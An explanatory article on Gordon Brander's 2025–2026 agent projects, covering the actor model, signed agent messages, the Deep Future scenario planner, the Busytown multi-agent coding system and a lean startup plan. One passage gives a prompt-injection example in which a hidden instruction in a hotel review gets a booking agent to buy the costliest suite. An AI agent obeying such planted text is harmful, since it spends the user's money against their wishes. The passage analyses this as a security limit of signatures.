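The first rule prevents a common bug. If two agents read the same list, each add an item and save it, the second save can erase the first agent's item. If one actor owns the list, the others send their items to that actor, which adds them one at a time. Together the rules also make it easier to add agents and computers. Brander imagines hundreds of agents on one machine and eventually millions across the internet.

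Programmers have also worked out ways to organise actors. In a supervisor tree, a parent actor monitors its children. If one fails, the parent restarts it, stops it, or passes the problem up to its own parent. In scatter-gather, a coordinator sends questions to several actors at once and combines their replies. Brander notes that Claude Code already uses scatter-gather to explore a codebase. In context folding, Brander does nearly the same thing, acting as the coordinator himself.

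The comparison has limits. Coding agents usually work on the same program, but the first rule forbids that kind of shared state. Each agent can have its own copy of the files, as Brander's have had, but then someone must merge the copies. Conflicting versions are a problem he also complained about in peer-to-peer networks. Supervision is also harder. When an ordinary actor fails, it often crashes, and its parent can detect that. A language model can instead return a confident wrong answer, which its parent may pass on.

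### What a signature proves

Brander adds cryptographic signatures for agents that belong to strangers, an idea he had proposed in an earlier essay about signing everything. Each agent would sign its messages with its own key, so it couldn't deny having sent them. Other agents could then record its behaviour, share the record through networks of agents they trust, and decide whether to deal with it.

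Brander would build the protocol from existing parts. He would take message signing from Nostr and a method for replacing keys from the AT Protocol, which Bluesky uses. UCAN, the permission scheme in Noosphere, would let a user delegate authority to an agent, and the agent to a sub-agent. In the simplest version, an agent is a web address that receives signed messages from other agents. He thinks this is easier than decentralising social media, because each message goes to one recipient instead of many.

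Suppose a hotel's agent offers a traveller's agent a room for €90 and signs the offer. If the hotel later denies it, the traveller can show the signed message to anyone. The signature proves that someone with the hotel agent's private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the room exists, that the agent is honest, or that a thief hasn't copied the key.

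It also does not prove that the agent was following its owner's wishes. The traveller's agent might read a hotel review containing a hidden instruction to book the most expensive suite. If the agent obeys, it will sign the booking with its own valid key. UCAN could limit the damage, for example by capping the agent's spending at €100, but it would not detect the trick.

Brander suggests JSON Web Tokens as the simplest way to prove who sent a message. His plan needs tokens signed with a private key. Some tokens are instead signed with a secret that both sides know, so either side could have written the message and no one else can tell which one did.

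Reputation can be manipulated because new keys are easy to create. An agent with a bad record can discard its key and start again, and one owner can create thousands of agents to praise each other. Networks of trust help if agents ignore praise from strangers, but then honest newcomers have trouble getting started. A good record may also become uninformative if the owner switches to a different model but keeps the same key.

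### From essays to logs

Brander had meanwhile decided to write differently. In *Dropping to log-level*, published on 7 April 2026, he explained that he usually explored a set of ideas first, then wrote an essay recording a route through them. He couldn't do this for AI because his way of working had changed repeatedly in four months.

Brander describes a model as a map of the parts of a system that aren't changing. In a disruption, he says, "everything changes", so an elaborate model fits the recent past too closely and is out of date before its author finishes it. Programmers who can't understand why a system is misbehaving read its log, a list of timestamped events, and look for patterns. Brander planned to do the same in the newsletter, moving from "theory" to "practice" by publishing work in progress, technical posts and fragments instead of essays.

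Brander kept writing essays. *Agents are actors* appeared 13 days later and *POSIWID* ten days after that, and both are mostly theory. The actor model he recommended dates from 1973, so at least one elaborate model had lasted well in his view.

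## Software built with and for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Brander announced Deep Future, his scenario-planning agent, in October 2025. In the Squishy Computer post *Deep Future*, he compared it to Deep Research, a type of agent that searches for sources and writes a report on them. He had used scenario planning at Mozilla and Google, and wanted software to do much of the work.

The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations, supported Brander's research through its AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship. The 12-week programme, which ran from 14 July to 3 October, offered participants $25,000 to $50,000 to build AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. The foundation planned to end the programme by inviting participants to present their work to potential funders, including itself.

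### How Deep Future was meant to work

Brander pictures the future as a cone that widens with time, because more outcomes are possible further ahead. An ordinary plan is one line through the cone, towards the outcome the planner wants. A scenario planner draws several lines through different parts of the cone and looks for a strategy that would work along most of them.

In his opening example, someone reads a news story about rare-earth minerals and asks Deep Future for an analysis. He lists what the agent would produce but doesn't work through the example. His seven stages might apply to it like this:

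1. **Framing.** The user and the agent settle on a focal question, such as "How secure will a chip maker's supply of rare earths be in ten years?"
2. **Environmental scanning.** The agent collects facts about mines, export rules, defence spending and recycling, and lists the main companies and governments.
3. **Structural analysis.** It works out how these forces affect each other and ranks them by impact and uncertainty. High prices, for instance, encourage new mines, which later bring prices down.
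4. **Scenario identification.** It picks two important and uncertain forces, perhaps export restrictions and the search for substitutes, and crosses them in a two-by-two grid. This gives four possible futures, one of which has tight restrictions and no good substitute.
5. **Scenario development.** It describes each future in detail, including how companies and governments might behave.
6. **Signpost monitoring.** It lists early signs of each future, such as a new export licence rule, and watches for them.
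7. **Strategic development.** It looks for strategies that hold up in all four futures and writes contingency plans for particular ones.

Brander chose an agent over a program that runs the same steps every time because a discovery during the fifth stage might require going back to the second. His prototypes had a small set of tools, a library of prompts adapted from established scenario methods, and a memory system like that of MemGPT. MemGPT moves information between a model's limited context window and outside storage, so an agent can return to earlier research that no longer fits in the window.

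The agent also saved its scanning results, so a user could trace an assumption back to the fact or event behind it. This helps the user check what is in the analysis, but it can't reveal forces the agent missed.

Brander wrote that Deep Future would finish "a multi-day strategic analysis in 15 min". The figure comes from the imagined scene with the news story, not from a timed trial. Later in the post he admitted that the early results were "not as good as an experienced facilitator", but added that "speed has a quality all its own". He reported no evaluation, and there is no known independent one. A basic test would be to give the agent and a human facilitator the same question, then have experts judge both analyses without knowing which was which.

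Brander later described Deep Future more ambitiously, saying in Squishy Computer's *Strategy in four worlds* that it tested strategies against "thousands of possible futures", whereas the original method needed about four. More scenarios help only if they differ in ways that matter. The model can leave the same force out of all of them, and Brander himself thinks that chatbots tend towards bland sameness.

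A reader with experience of scenario planning raised a different problem in a comment at Forethought, a research organisation. The reader argued that much of its value comes from having the right people think about the future together in a room. If software does this for them, decision-makers may lose the skill and feel less connected to future generations. They may also consider fewer options, because nobody with inside knowledge took part.

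In a reply on the same page, someone described Brander as having a similar view and wanting tools that help people do more scenario planning. His design partly supports this, since the agent guides the user through choosing a question and identifying forces. The reader's next question is whether busy organisations would use the time saved for more planning or for something else, but Brander has published nothing about how customers used the product.

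### Risk, uncertainty and four kinds of environment

In *Strategy in four worlds*, Brander explains why a planner would want scenarios instead of a forecast. He starts with the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A person faces risk when they know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, and uncertainty when they don't know what the outcomes are. Brander warns that people who treat uncertainty as risk give precise numbers to things they don't know, or ignore whatever they can't measure.

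Brander distinguishes risks, such as rolling a six, from uncertainties. "Aligning AGI is an uncertainty", he writes. Aligning AGI means getting an artificial general intelligence to pursue the goals people intend. His reasons are that we don't know what kinds of intelligence are possible, which routes lead to alignment, or even whether our concepts of intelligence and alignment make sense.

He then sorts environments into four kinds. The labels match those of Cynefin, a framework for managers developed by Dave Snowden.

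| Environment | Brander's example | Cause and effect | His advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Production line | Obvious | Calculate the best option |
| Complicated | Rocket science | Experts can work it out | Analyse, probe and forecast |
| Complex | Climate change | Feedback makes it indirect | Use scenarios and choose a robust strategy |
| Chaotic | Stampeding crowd | Nobody can trace it | React fast and survive |

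In a complex environment, an attempt to learn about the system can change it. Brander's example is China's campaign against sparrows during the Great Leap Forward. Officials blamed the birds for eating grain and had people kill hundreds of millions of them. They optimised one quantity and ignored the feedback. Sparrows also ate insects, and locusts then destroyed far more of the crop.

A robust strategy gives up the best possible result for an acceptable one across many futures. Suppose the chip maker can buy from one cheap supplier or split its orders between two. With one supplier, it earns $100 million if trade stays open and loses $50 million if a government cuts exports. With two, it earns $40 million in the first case and $20 million in the second. The single supplier offers the highest profit, but using two is more robust because the company makes money either way.

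A Bayesian, who treats all uncertainty as a matter of probability, would reply that the company's choice implies a probability anyway. Let p be the chance that trade stays open. One supplier has the higher expected profit when

100p − 50(1 − p) > 40p + 20(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 54%. A manager who wants the highest expected profit and chooses two suppliers is therefore acting as if p were lower than that. On this view it is better to state the number, so that others can question it and the manager can revise it when the evidence changes.

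The reply is strong when the planner knows the outcomes and what each is worth. Even then, the choice reveals only a range for p, and a company that would go bankrupt after losing $50 million might sensibly choose two suppliers at p = 80%. The reply is weaker when the list omits an important outcome. A Bayesian can add a category called "something else", but then has to guess both its probability and its consequences.

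Scenario planners also make rough judgements of likelihood when they decide which futures are plausible enough to examine. George Wright, a professor of strategy, presented scenario methods as an alternative to probabilistic forecasting in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. George Wright, April 7, 2016* (2016). Brander combines the two by recommending forecasting techniques for judging the forces behind a scenario. One of Deep Future's advisers, Nuño Sempere, was on a team that won a forecasting competition by a wide margin.

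Brander also draws too sharp a boundary between environments. Weather is mathematically chaotic, but forecasters give useful probabilities for the next few days. How far ahead someone needs to see can matter as much as the kind of system. Brander does call his categories heuristics and says real problems usually mix them.

In October 2025 Brander thought language models might soon match superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Forecasters usually answer questions that someone has already defined, but a scenario planner has to work out which questions to ask. Good forecasts would therefore improve Deep Future's signposts without showing that its scenarios covered the right possibilities.

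In Squishy Computer on 5 February 2026, Brander was still presenting Deep Future as current work. He had been offering it to a limited number of "founding partners" and keeping a waitlist, but there is no known public record of a general release or of what those partners thought of it. According to a comment at Forethought about the 2025 fellowship, several unnamed projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support.

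### Busytown

Two days after that post, Brander created a code repository for Busytown, a program in which several coding agents work on the same software. In *busytown*, the guide published with the code, he calls it "A town full of busy little guys who do things".

Each agent is a separate copy of Claude Code. The agents coordinate through a queue of events stored in SQLite, a database that fits in a single file. Each event is a short record with a number, type, time, sender and any details. A program called the runner checks the queue, once a second by default, and passes new events to the agents that listen for their type. Agents can run at the same time, but each handles its events one by one.

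Two more tables coordinate the agents. One stores a cursor for each agent, marking the last event it has read. The other records claims. If several agents listen for the same type of event and only one should act, the first to claim the event handles it.

A user can add an agent to Busytown by writing a text file that lists the events it listens for and the tools it may use, followed by instructions in plain English. An agent can also be an ordinary script, since simple jobs such as formatting code don't need a language model. Busytown can also turn file changes into events. Its dashboard lets the user allow or deny an agent's request for permission.

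Busytown comes with agents for planning, coding and reviewing. Suppose a user writes a document describing a feature that lets a note-taking app export notes as text files. If the reviewer rejects the first attempt, these are the main events, leaving out those added by file changes:

| Event | Type | Sender | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plan.request | User | The user has asked for the export feature |
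| 2 | plan.created | Plan agent | It has read the request and the code, and written a plan |
| 3 | code.review | Code agent | It has changed the code and wants a review |
| 4 | review.created | Review agent | It has found that long titles break the export; verdict "revise" |
| 5 | plan.created | Plan agent | It has read the review and written a new plan |
| 6 | code.review | Code agent | It has fixed the export |
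| 7 | review.created | Review agent | Verdict "approve" |

The loop continues until the reviewer approves, and Brander's guide gives no maximum number of rounds. A reviewer that is too strict could keep the agents running and costing money, and one that is too lenient could approve faulty code. The reviewer may also miss the same faults as the coder, because both run on Claude Code. A user could reduce this risk by adding a script that runs the app's tests.

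The queue can lose work if an agent crashes. Suppose the code agent reads event 5, which contains the new plan. Busytown moves the agent's cursor to 5 before the agent has done any work. If the agent then crashes, on restart it looks only for events numbered above 5, so it never receives the plan again. It doesn't request a review, so the reviewer has nothing to do, and the export feature stays broken without any agent reporting a problem.

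Programmers call this at-most-once delivery. The record of event 5 is still in the database, so a user who notices the gap can send the plan again. Busytown could instead move the cursor after the agent finishes, but then a crash near the end would make the agent repeat the job. This could also cause trouble, since the code agent would start from files it had already half changed. A safer design would save the code before each job, restore it after a crash, and then try again.

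In April 2026, two months after creating Busytown, Brander recommended direct messages between agents, following the actor model. The main difference from Busytown is that an actor needs the recipient's address, whereas a Busytown agent reports what it has done and the runner determines which agents receive the report. Someone could therefore add a security reviewer that listens for code.review to Busytown without changing the code agent, provided that its verdicts didn't conflict with the existing reviewer's.

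The queue also keeps the whole project's history in one place, which suits Brander's shift towards using logs. With direct messages, someone would have to collect records from every agent. But direct messages work better between strangers on different computers, because the sender can encrypt a message for one recipient and nobody has to run a shared database.

Busytown follows the actor rule that each agent handles one message at a time, but its agents also share files. If a user requests two features, the code agent might start on the second while the reviewer is still checking the first. Unless each feature has its own copy of the files, the reviewer could see code from both.

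There is little sign that many people used Busytown. Ecosyste.ms' *busytown* (2026) lists changes up to 22 February, but the index last checked the repository that day. Repo Appraisals' *gordonbrander busytown*, an unsigned review from about May, lists 43 stars (users' bookmarks) and four copies. The reviewer complained that work on the code hadn't continued. Brander may have moved the work elsewhere. In April he wrote of building a "multi-agent factory" without naming it, and the word "factories" also appears in Busytown's one-line description.

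### A company of two people and many agents

The factory was part of a plan for a new company. In *Barbells* (18 April 2026), Brander applied an investment strategy associated with the writer Nassim Taleb. An investor puts perhaps 90% of their money in very safe assets and 10% in risky ones that could pay a great deal, and avoids anything in between. An investor with $100 would lose $10 if the risky part became worthless and gain $90 if it grew tenfold, before any return on the safe part.

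For a company, the safe part is spending little, so that it survives long enough to get lucky, and the risky part is a series of cheap experiments. Brander budgeted at least $200 a month for AI use and planned to spend about 90% of his time building and 10% meeting people at conferences. Subconscious had first formed a team and raised money, but he argued that an entrepreneur could now start without doing either.

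He and a co-founder, whom he did not name, were building three things to make experiments cheaper:

- an agent factory that would produce prototypes overnight
- a set of interface parts that agents could assemble into screens
- a release system that automatically tests every change and immediately publishes it

Brander expected agents to soon write, test and release most of the code. He and his co-founder could then try an idea, see whether anyone wanted it, and move on. Automatic release makes good tests very important, because if an agent misunderstands a request and writes both the code and its tests, the code can pass and reach users with the mistake.

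Brander estimated that coding agents had made him about three times as fast, and guessed that factories might make him ten times as fast. He didn't say what he was measuring. It is easier to write three times as much code than to finish three times as many features, and neither guarantees a product that people want.

Developers can also misjudge their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and Brander was writing new prototypes, so the trial doesn't refute his estimate of three times. It is still a good reason not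 to treat a personal impression as a measurement.

A faster factory may also help the company less than one would expect from the numbers. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, five to build the prototype and five to find people and learn whether they want it. If agents build the prototype ten times as fast, the experiment still takes five and a half days, so the founders can run fewer than twice as many experiments.

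Ten days before *Barbells*, Brander had argued that finding those people was becoming the hard part. His example in *The bottleneck shifts to distribution* (8 April 2026) was MemPalace, an AI memory system that attracted attention because the actress Milla Jovovich was one of its creators. He reasoned that when agents make software plentiful, attention becomes scarce because people have no more time to look at software than before. He predicted that developers would compete for attention through stunts and celebrities, but that the biggest winners would be those promoted by platforms that already have users, such as Google, Apple's App Store or OpenAI. He expected these platforms to charge heavily for access and a few products to take most of the audience.

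One famous actress is weak evidence for a general rule, but the argument fits his own experience. Subconscious closed partly because it hadn't found enough people who wanted it, and Busytown drew only a few dozen stars despite being free and openly available. With cheaper prototypes, he might have learned sooner that Subconscious had too few users, but he wouldn't have gained more of them. His plan for reaching people consisted mainly of the conferences and was much less developed than his plan for building.

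Brander ended *Barbells* by asking whether the new approach would work and answering, "Let's find out." He had not named a product, and there is no known public record of customers, revenue or a launch since then.
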